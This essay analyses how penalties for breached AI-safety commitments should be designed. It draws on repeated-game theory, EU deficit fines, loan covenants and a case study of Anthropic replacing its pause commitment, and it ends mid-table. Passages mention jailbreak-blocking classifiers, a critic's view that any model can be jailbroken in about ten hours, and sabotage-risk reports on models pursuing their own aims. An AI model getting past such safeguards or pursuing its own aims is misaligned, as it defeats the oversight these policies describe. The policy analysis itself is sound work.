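The grim trigger is the purest all-or-nothing penalty, and there is a good theoretical case for it. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes the economist Dilip Abreu's argument that the severity of the punishments a cartel can credibly threaten fundamentally limits how far its members can collude, so harsher credible threats sustain more cooperation.

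Abreu (1988) proved in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* that any pattern of behaviour that credible threats can sustain can also be sustained with one fixed punishment for each player. The other players apply this punishment after any breach by that player, large or small, and restart it from the beginning if the player resists.

Graduated penalties may still be useful, because Abreu's framework relies on two conditions that are doubtful for AI commitments. The first is that everyone can see exactly what everyone else has done, so a threat that works never has to be carried out and its harshness does no harm. The second is that the threats are credible, though only in the narrow sense that no player would gain by backing out of the punishment alone.

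### What false alarms do to a grim trigger

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels whose members see the market price but not how much the others sell. The price falls if somebody cheats, but also if demand is weak. In their model, a price below a set level triggers a period of ordinary competition, after which the members cooperate again. They have to go through with this price war even when nobody has cheated, because if they excused low prices, members could cheat without being punished.

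Evidence about AI safety is often just as ambiguous. Suppose the developers' audits wrongly indicate a breach in 5% of quarters. Under a grim trigger, an agreement that both developers keep perfectly would last 1/0.05 = 20 quarters on average, or five years. It would have a 36% chance of still being in force after five years.

A temporary punishment avoids this. If δ is 0.98 and a real breach sets off the alarm half the time, suspending cooperation for three quarters is enough to deter a breach. The companies then keep 87% of what they would gain from an agreement with no false alarms, compared with 29% under the grim trigger.

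Those figures hold the quality of the evidence fixed, which somewhat understates how well the grim trigger can work. The companies could agree to end cooperation only on evidence so strong that it wrongly indicates a breach once in 1,000 quarters. They would then keep 95% of the gains, and the threat would still deter them even if only one breach in ten left evidence that strong. This is close to James Mirrlees's argument for severe penalties that almost never apply. A severe penalty can therefore still work when evidence is noisy, but only if its trigger is very strict. It also depends on the companies carrying out the penalty when the evidence appears.

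### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

After a breach, the grim trigger leaves both developers earning 1 a quarter when they could be earning 3. The developer that kept the commitment therefore has a strong reason to propose dropping the punishment and cooperating again. If the other developer expected this before it broke the commitment, the threat would not have deterred it.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position where both would prefer another position under the same agreement. The grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer cooperation to the punishment.

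Cooperation can survive if the punishment hurts only the offender. In the two-developer example, the offender could run its tests for one quarter while its rival skips them. The offender earns 0 and the rival earns 5, so the rival has no reason to call off the punishment. Over two quarters, the offender gets 5 + 0 = 5 by cheating and 3 + 3 = 6 by complying, so one quarter of punishment is enough to deter a developer that values the two quarters almost equally. If the offender refuses to accept the punishment, it starts again. Günther (2017), in *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, found a mistake in one step of Farrell and Maskin's proof, but their result stands.

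Punishing an offender by letting its rival skip safety tests would be terrible for the public. A fine could punish the offender more safely. The threat of a fine is also more credible than the threat of a ban of the same size, because a fine moves money from the offender to somebody else, while a ban on a useful product destroys value that the offender, its customers and the government could all share by cancelling the ban.

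Farrell and Maskin may be too pessimistic about a regulator that oversees many companies, because their model has only two players. If a regulator forgives one developer, all the others learn something about its resolve. A regulator that cares about later cases involving those developers could rationally impose a penalty even if doing so leaves it worse off in the current case.

### The EU fines that nobody paid

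Since the 1990s the European Union has threatened to fine euro-area countries that run excessive budget deficits, normally those above 3% of GDP. Governments decide whether to punish other governments, knowing they might be next, so there has always been reason to doubt the threat.

In 2011 the EU tried to make fines for excessive deficits more likely to be carried out by making them nearly automatic. Under *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, the European Commission had 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP after the Council, where national governments vote, found that a country had taken no effective action on its deficit. The fine then took effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejected it within 10 days.

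On 12 July 2016 the Council made that finding against both Spain and Portugal. Four weeks later it had cancelled both fines.

| Country | GDP in 2015 | Fine at 0.2% | What the country paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | €1,081 billion | €2,162 million | Nothing |
| Portugal | €179 billion | €359 million | Nothing |

The rules allowed a smaller fine or none in exceptional economic circumstances, but the Council found no such circumstances in either country. Spain's economy had grown by 3.2% in 2015. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2017), by one measure Spain made no cumulative budgetary effort from 2013 to 2015, although the Council had recommended an effort worth 3% of GDP. The governments cancelled the fine through a different exception, which let a country submit a "reasoned request" for leniency. They cited Spain's earlier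 reforms, its difficult economic conditions and its new promises.

Political concerns beyond the budget probably mattered more. Britain had voted to leave the EU that June, and The Local reported that the Commission dropped the fines because it feared adding to anti-EU feeling. France and Italy wanted leniency, while Germany defended the rules. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, called a rigid approach "counterproductive and punitive", according to EU Reporter.

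The automatic procedure even helped the offenders. The Commission recommended cancelling the fines, and as The Portugal News explained, that recommendation took effect because no qualified majority opposed it in time. The procedure made it hard for governments to overrule the Commission, but that did little to deter violations once the Commission itself wanted to be lenient.

The threat of fines had some effect. To avoid them, Portugal promised a further budget adjustment worth 0.25% of GDP in 2017, and Spain announced changes to its corporate tax. These were only promises, though, and both countries were facing fines because they had failed to follow the Council's recommendations.

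The EU later concluded that its fines were too large to use. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites a 2020 review that found both the Commission and the Council reluctant to impose financial sanctions. The 2024 reform lowered the fines to make them easier to use. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), as amended, now sets a fine of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the country takes effective action. The Council must intensify the sanctions at each six-monthly review if the country still hasn't complied. The separate 0.2% fine from 2011 remained in force, and in October 2025 the Commission proposed bringing it into line with the reform.

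For an economy the size of Spain's in 2015, the new maximum fine would be about €541 million every six months, which would take two years to add up to the fine that Spain escaped. Unlike the old single fine, the new one grows with delay. A government that delays for two years pays four times as much as one that acts within six months, so a country that has already been fined has a reason to act quickly.

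It is less clear that smaller fines will be more credible. Portugal had argued that a fine would make it harder to reduce its deficit. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), the governments rejected this argument because 0.2% of GDP was "small enough" to be compatible with reducing the deficit, but they then cancelled the fine. If the main drawback of fining a country is the political row, a fine a quarter of the size may cause a row nearly as big.

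### What lenders do after a breach

A severe threat works better in bank loans. The trigger is all-or-nothing because even a slight breach of a covenant lets the lender recall the loan, and an immediate recall could ruin the borrower. But Chava and Roberts (2008) note in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* that breaches rarely lead to a recall. Lenders use the threat of one to negotiate.

Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, read the regulatory filings of 500 US companies that had recently broken a covenant for the first time in at least a year. In 63% of cases, the company reported that the lender had waived the breach and didn't mention any further action. In 32%, it reported that the lender had done something:

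- 24% had their credit reduced.
- 15% had to pay more interest.
- 7% had to provide more collateral.

Some lenders did more than one of these. Companies don't have to disclose every term of a waiver, so the true share of lenders that acted may be higher. Only 4% of the borrowers reported ending the loan arrangement within two quarters.

These milder responses still hurt companies. Before a breach, the average company was adding debt worth 0.8% of its assets each quarter. Two quarters afterwards, it was reducing its debt by 0.25% of its assets each quarter. Chava and Roberts found that investment fell by about 13% after a breach. They compared companies just on either side of a covenant's limit, so a decline in the business is unlikely to explain the drop.

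Lenders overlook most small breaches. In *Lender Forbearance*, Bird, Ertan and colleagues (2020) used company accounts to work out when borrowers had crossed their limits, and estimated that lenders act on only about 11% of breaches. This is much lower than Roberts and Sufi's 32% because it includes breaches that were never reported as violations in the filings. Bird and colleagues warn that their measure of breaches is imprecise and put more weight on the pattern than on the exact rate. Lenders were more likely to act when the breach was severe, and less likely when they had recently let the borrower off.

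Renegotiation is also a normal part of lending. *Renegotiation of financial contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) examined 1,000 loan agreements and found that borrowers and lenders renegotiated more than 90% of those meant to last over a year. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations involved a covenant breach or a missed payment. *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* (Roberts) found that loans are typically renegotiated every nine months. Similarly, an AI developer that asks to change its commitments isn't necessarily trying to escape them.

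Covenants seem to be worth having even though lenders rarely use their harshest power. *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment* (Adler, 2025) uses an economic model to estimate that total investment is 4.7% higher with covenants than without them, presumably because lenders are more willing to lend when they can intervene. In the model, companies also bear costs when they try to avoid a breach.

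The lender's threat is credible mainly because the lender gains from carrying it out, through a higher interest rate or more collateral. Even recalling the loan returns the lender's money, if the borrower has it. The EU's governments had little to gain from fining Spain. This difference seems to matter more than the severity of the written penalty, and a government dealing with an AI developer is in a position more like the EU's.

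### Stopping a leading AI developer

The European Commission has the legal power to stop a leading developer from selling its models in the EU. If a developer breached a serious commitment, would a government with that power use it?

In the earlier example, the developer would lose about $5 billion in sales over three months, but much of the cost would fall on others. Businesses that have built products on its models would have to switch suppliers or stop operating. Its employees, its investors and the companies that rent it computing power would also lose money. All of them would have a strong reason to lobby for a shorter ban, while the public that the ban protects would barely notice the benefit.

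If a tenth of the developer's customers left permanently during the ban, it would lose another $2 billion every year, most of it to competitors. The prospect of that loss strengthens deterrence if the ban happens, but it also gives the government a respectable reason to hesitate, because customers might move to a developer with weaker safeguards or to one in a rival country. A ban on training new models raises a similar worry. If the developer leads its foreign competitors by six months, a three-month halt would halve its home country's lead.

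A government might also depend on the developer. If its agencies use the company's models to defend their computer networks, punishing the company with a full stop would weaken those defences. This dependence will probably grow as models improve, so the threat could become less believable just as breaches become more dangerous. A developer can increase the dependence by making its models difficult to replace.

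Evidence from lending supports the same conclusion. Bird and colleagues found that lenders enforced less often when the borrower could easily get money elsewhere. A developer that could earn most of its revenue in other countries would have similar bargaining power over any one regulator. Lenders also enforced less often, by about 4 percentage points, when voting rules made it hard for a group of them to act. An international body that needed many governments to agree before it could stop a developer would face the same problem on a larger scale.

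Governments could still use narrower penalties. The court orders that California wants against OpenAI could restrict the company's testing but leave customers with the products they already use, so a judge could grant them without causing the disruption of a full ban. A government could also block a developer's next model and leave its current ones on sale. That threat would be less severe than a full ban but much easier to carry out.

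### How to make the threat believable

Supporters of severe penalties can answer that a government can make its threats credible, including by taking the decision away from politicians. For example, a law could make permission to sell a model expire every quarter unless an auditor confirms that the developer is keeping its commitments. A government that wanted to spare the developer would then have to intervene publicly, whereas today it can just do nothing.

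The EU's experience shows that the strength of an automatic rule depends on its exceptions and on the body that triggers it. In 2011, EU lawmakers made it hard for governments to block a fine, but they left the Commission free to recommend cancelling it. An automatic rule for AI would need a short list of exceptions, which should probably not include requests for leniency based on past efforts and new promises.

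Automatic penalties also punish developers when the evidence against them is wrong. If each of six developers has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a quarterly audit, and the errors are independent, the rule has a 26% chance of stopping at least one innocent developer each quarter. A legislature would soon repeal a law that did this. The rule could work if the automatic part were brief, such as a week's halt while a second auditor checks the result, or if it applied only to facts that are hard to get wrong, such as a missing report.

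Governments can also give the decision to an independent enforcer that neither buys the developer's models nor answers to voters who use them. A single enforcer would avoid the delays of getting many governments to agree. Chava and Roberts found that after a breach, investment fell by 2.3% of capital at companies with one lender and by 0.3% at companies that had borrowed from a large group. They suggest that borrowers with many lenders behaved better to begin with, so the number of enforcers may explain only part of the gap. Formal independence isn't enough to ensure enforcement. The Commission is supposed to be independent of national governments, but it backed away from the fines when it feared a political backlash. An agency with a narrower job might be firmer, since it would have no other policies to protect.

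A severe penalty could be easier to carry out if every leading developer promised to pause whenever one of them had to. A government could then stop the offender without handing its market to rivals or giving up the country's lead. Foreign developers would have to make the same promise to remove the fear of falling behind abroad. Even then, a joint pause would punish companies that had done nothing wrong and leave customers without an alternative, so almost everyone involved would want to renegotiate it. A developer can also withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did with its own pause commitment.

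A more limited promise might hold up better. Rivals could agree that, while the offender is banned, they will keep their own safeguards in place, stick to their existing release dates, and serve the offender's essential customers, such as hospitals. They would still gain some business from the ban, so they would have no reason to ask the government to lift it early. Customers would lose less, and the government would have less to fear from carrying out the ban.

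## Anthropic's pause commitment and why it was dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to stop work on its models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never had to act on it. This is the best-documented case of an AI developer imposing an all-or-nothing consequence on itself. Anthropic has published every version of the policy, and the employee who led the rewrite has explained at length what he thought was wrong with the old version.

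### The promise and its exception

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. If a model was going to reach a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's own summary, which said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable.

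The policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 this covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A year later, version 2.0 widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The new condition was far more likely to be met because it did not require an imminent catastrophe. If Anthropic used the clause, it would have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

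Anthropic (2026) lists the versions on its policy page.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises a pause, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Widens the exception to cover competitors with weaker safeguards; allows six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold and splits the threshold for AI research in two |
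| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
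| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

### Small lapses had no consequence

A pause was the consequence of missing safeguards. The old policy set no comparable consequence for lesser failures, and Anthropic reported four of these in October 2024:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage arguably required.
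- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems fair. It responded mostly by changing the policy. It doubled the interval between evaluations, cleared up the ambiguities and noted that its methods couldn't yet support a confident estimate of the buffer. It also began tracking the gaps in its testing. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

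Publishing these lapses did Anthropic very little harm, so the episode can't show how candid the company would have been about a finding that stopped its work.

### Pressure near the threshold

Holden Karnofsky, who defended promises of this kind in his 2024 primer on if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives an insider's account of how the prospect of a pause affected the company's judgement.

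He is far from neutral. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it. He joined full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for the rewrite the following month. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. The post gives his personal views, not the company's.

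The policy did lead Anthropic to do some difficult work. ASL-3 required strong defences against jailbreaks that could help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers prioritised building classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. These are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. Getting the rest of the company to cooperate was harder. Engineers had to run the classifiers on live products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners selling Claude on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy, but he is unsure the result was worth the effort.

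He calls the effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and systems, but it also focused the staff on a few measures against the theft of model weights, perhaps drawing them away from duller improvements elsewhere.

Staff generally understood the next levels, however, to require protection against government-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause.

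If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, the policy would require it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic's risk assessments were under pressure is fairly credible, even though it supports the change he wanted, because companies don't usually volunteer this. His view that the pressure never led to an unreasonable decision is much weaker evidence, because people under pressure to reach a conclusion often come to find it reasonable.

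Anthropic's decisions at the lower level fit Karnofsky's account. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic acknowledged possible risk early when the safeguards were ready and practical, whereas Karnofsky felt pressure not to acknowledge risk when the alternative was a pause. This is what one would expect if having to pause penalises a company for reporting risk honestly.

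Anthropic's February 2026 decision about Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. It announced that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk anyway, in effect creating a middle step between crossing the threshold and not crossing it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

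### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old structure could not last. Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to make other developers take the same precautions. One company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. On the last point, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

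Anthropic could have kept the pause and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This matters for penalty design because a developer facing a severe consequence can usually escape it by redefining what counts as a breach, which is much harder for outsiders to notice than an announcement that the consequence has been dropped.

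In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic justified the change by pointing to competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky doesn't think a pause by Anthropic alone would have warned anybody, because the company would have had to stop once it could no longer show that the risk was low, which might be long before it could persuade others that the risk was high. He argues that a pause before then would look like a false alarm and would help rivals raise money and hire staff. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

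Karnofsky's argument is strong against a pause that starts automatically at the first sign of danger, but weaker as a case against all promises to pause. Anthropic could, for example, have promised a pause of fixed length, or one that covered only the release of new models. In his post, Karnofsky doesn't discuss such intermediate consequences in any detail, perhaps because he thinks any of them would bring back the pressure to avoid findings that trigger them.

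### What replaced it

Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks it should continue given the danger. If that decision rests partly on how little Anthropic adds to the risk from other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

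A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals that Anthropic grades in public. These are explicitly "not hard commitments". The company can change them, though it promises to try not to lower a goal just because it missed it. Karnofsky expects ordinary workplace pressure to motivate staff, because "leadership will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect this" if they miss a goal. He admits that this is a weaker threat than having to stop training models, but he thinks people work harder towards a goal they can reach, as a runner does when chasing a personal best rather than a world record.

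By early April 2026, Anthropic had announced that it had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both were real tasks, but starting projects and writing reports are about the easiest goals to meet. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which will be a better test.

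Some firmer promises remain. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Its stronger promises, including any to delay its own work, are now conditional. They apply if other relevant developers are taking the same precautions or if Anthropic has a clear lead. It also says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. (A separate document deals with its legal duties.)

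Anthropic promises "proportional" corrective action once it has substantiated a report of noncompliance with the policy itself. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company has kept its main procedural promises. The penalty is graduated in principle, but Anthropic decides both how serious the breach was and what response would be proportional, so the outside check probably matters more than the wording of the promise.

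The change therefore replaced a severe consequence with mild ones and moved most of the demanding safeguards from Anthropic's promises into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic can fall short of a recommendation without breaking a promise. A developer could have made the first change without the second by leaving its promises in place and attaching milder, graduated consequences to breaking them.

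### A promise that can be changed at will

Critics objected most to the claim that the old policy had been a commitment at all, since nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the original terms. They argued that if a company can rewrite its promise whenever it wants, it was only ever going to pause when its leaders thought that was a good idea.

Karnofsky replies that changing the policy took him a year of hard work, so "revise anytime" is a poor description. He has a point, because a promise that takes a year to undo can still affect many decisions in the meantime, as the jailbreak defences show. But the resistance to changing it came from inside the company, and Anthropic overcame it before the pause had done the company any harm. Credible punishments usually need an enforcer who gains from carrying them out, and here the only enforcer was Anthropic, the company the pause would have hurt.

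The critics also accused Anthropic of letting people rely on the promise. One of them, replying to Karnofsky on the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen times when employees had said the policy bound the company. Some had told this critic that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect itself against state-backed hackers. The critic had predicted that Anthropic would change that requirement before it had to meet it, and says employees dismissed the prediction. Others in the discussion said people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise.

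Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its old policy was a binding commitment. He notes that the policy always allowed for revision, and he has asked for more specific examples of who promised what to whom. Even so, the prediction about state-backed hackers, which an outsider made from the published text, was right. An all-or-nothing promise that clearly can't be kept probably deters nobody, since everyone can work out that whoever made it will drop it rather than keep it.

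The same critic was unimpressed by the jailbreak defences and estimated that an attacker could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort. The critic called this a tentative view, formed after perhaps five hours' thought. If it is correct, the policy's best success did little to stop a determined attacker.

The last objection is that smaller consequences lead people to try less hard. A team that misses a Roadmap goal faces some embarrassment, but a team that missed an ASL-3 safeguard could have delayed the company's next model. Anthropic staff also debated this, and Karnofsky calls it an open question. His best evidence against the objection is that the old policy seemed to work mainly because everyone knew leadership had publicly backed a goal, which is also true of the Roadmap. But the one clear success came while the threat of a pause was in force, so nobody has yet seen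 how much a public goal can achieve without that threat.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund initially viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to view it more positively. They do not write on behalf of GovAI.

They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Under the old promise, a release without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps a regulator. A pause would also have been a credible warning. They don't expect a Risk Report to cause the same alarm, even if it concludes that the danger is unacceptably high and that Anthropic will proceed anyway. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

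They softened their view because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They compare three options. The first was to retain the promise and honour it, which would have meant falling behind. The second was to retain the promise but use the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the existing risk. The third was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in return. They prefer the third because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain commitments it won't follow.

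Some of the temptation they describe remains. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the danger from its competitors, and the main new obstacle is that it needs approval from the board and the trust. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They think it could have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

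### The honesty claim meets a real threshold

Karnofsky's most testable claim is that it is easier to write honest Risk Reports when certain conclusions no longer trigger "excessive/unreasonable self-imposed consequences". In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reached a conclusion that would have had extremely harmful consequences for the company under the old policy.

The conclusion concerned AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets the threshold at double the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling. Either observing or expecting this doubling can meet the threshold. Doubling means two years' progress in one, which is a much higher bar than making researchers twice as productive. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training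 by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

The old policy had a similar threshold, AI R&D-5. By Karnofsky's account, crossing it would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Under the new policy, a company that crosses the threshold carries out plans to work on unconventional security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and its own safeguards more thoroughly, and submit its Risk Reports to outside review. Anthropic had already started some of this work.

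In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The unredacted version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

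METR read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

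Anthropic's public report mildly understated how close the company was to its threshold of two. The report said "less than two" when the figure was 1.97. That was accurate, and Anthropic had a reason to suspect that the true figure was lower, but readers would not have guessed that the figure was so near the threshold. Anthropic had removed the pause but kept the threshold, which encourages this kind of answer.

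It was also the second time METR had criticized this part of a Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks between August and October examining internal data at Anthropic's invitation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic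 in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings with the US securities regulator show its position shifting over 15 days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares them:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
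|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The day before the last filing, Anthropic released a model that it did not think met the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. This assessment does not contradict the filing, because the filing concerned the company's overall progress.

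### What one declaration can prove

The declaration is what Karnofsky's claim would predict. Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold of the kind it had once felt great pressure to avoid, and it relied on expectations rather than waiting for firmer measurements. The August report counts against the claim, since the consequences were already mild when Anthropic published the less informative version. The milder consequences may have helped without being enough, because a company still has to consider its reputation, rivals and regulators.

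Faster progress could also explain the declaration. Suppose a company declares the threshold met once its private estimate of the acceleration passes some level. It might wait for an estimate of 3 if declaring means a pause, but declare at 2 if declaring means more record-keeping and security research. An estimate of 2.3 would then lead to a declaration only under the new policy, which would support Karnofsky. An estimate of 3.5 would lead to one under either policy, so the declaration wouldn't be evidence that the policy change had an effect. Outsiders can't tell which case applies, because the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models and the filing doesn't state how much acceleration Anthropic expects.

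Outside scrutiny is another possible cause. The declaration came five days after METR published. By then Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had already concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Staying silent would have looked bad under any policy. But Anthropic chose to let METR in, and it might have been less willing if a bad finding could have stopped its work. If so, the new policy contributed indirectly to the declaration, though there is no way to check.

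The filing also changed the incentives. A company that misleads investors in a share offering can be liable for their losses, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be frank, unrelated to its safety policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the whole industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Evidence of rapid acceleration strengthened that call.

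The August report may contain a better test, an embarrassing finding that Anthropic disclosed without an outside evaluator or a share offering to prompt it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and took a worse view of its past chemical and biological risk as a result. The gap must have opened by September 2025, when the old policy was in force and ASL-3 relied on such classifiers. Admitting it under that policy could have raised the question of a pause. But Anthropic had also admitted its lapses in October 2024, so it might have disclosed this one anyway.

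## How commitments are weakened a little at a time

Commitments are weakened gradually through many small breaches, new interpretations of their wording, and amendments to the commitments themselves. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its pause commitment in a single step and announced the change.

A penalty schedule can respond only to the small breaches, because only they have a severity, x, above zero. If a reinterpretation succeeds, or an amendment takes effect before the conduct that would have been a breach, x is zero and the developer owes nothing under any schedule.

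### Slices and drift

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. This is called salami tactics, because the offender takes the whole sausage one thin slice at a time. It works because the threatened punishment is too severe for each small violation.

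The child knows what he is doing, but an organisation can drift without anyone planning it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The original design assumed that hot gas would not damage the seals. When engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they investigated and decided that the seals had enough margin to tolerate it. From then on, they treated some damage as normal and compared each new case with what they had already accepted. After a worse case in 1985, managers put a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row.

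Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and didn't think they were taking an unacceptable risk. This is a problem for any theory of deterrence, because a penalty can't discourage people from a breach they don't notice they are committing. An AI developer that tests one model for three weeks instead of four, with no ill effects, may come to think of three weeks as the standard. To notice the change, somebody has to compare the developer's conduct with its original promise rather than with its previous release.

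### One breach cut into ten

How much a developer gains from slicing a breach into smaller ones depends on the penalty schedule. Suppose the developer can commit one breach of size 1 or ten of size 0.1, and a regulator judges each breach separately. Under all four schedules below, the penalty for the single large breach is 100.

| Penalty schedule | One breach of size 1 | Ten of size 0.1, judged separately | Ten of size 0.1, charged on the running total |
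|---|---|---|---|
| 100x² | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 100x | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 if x is at least 0.2, otherwise 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
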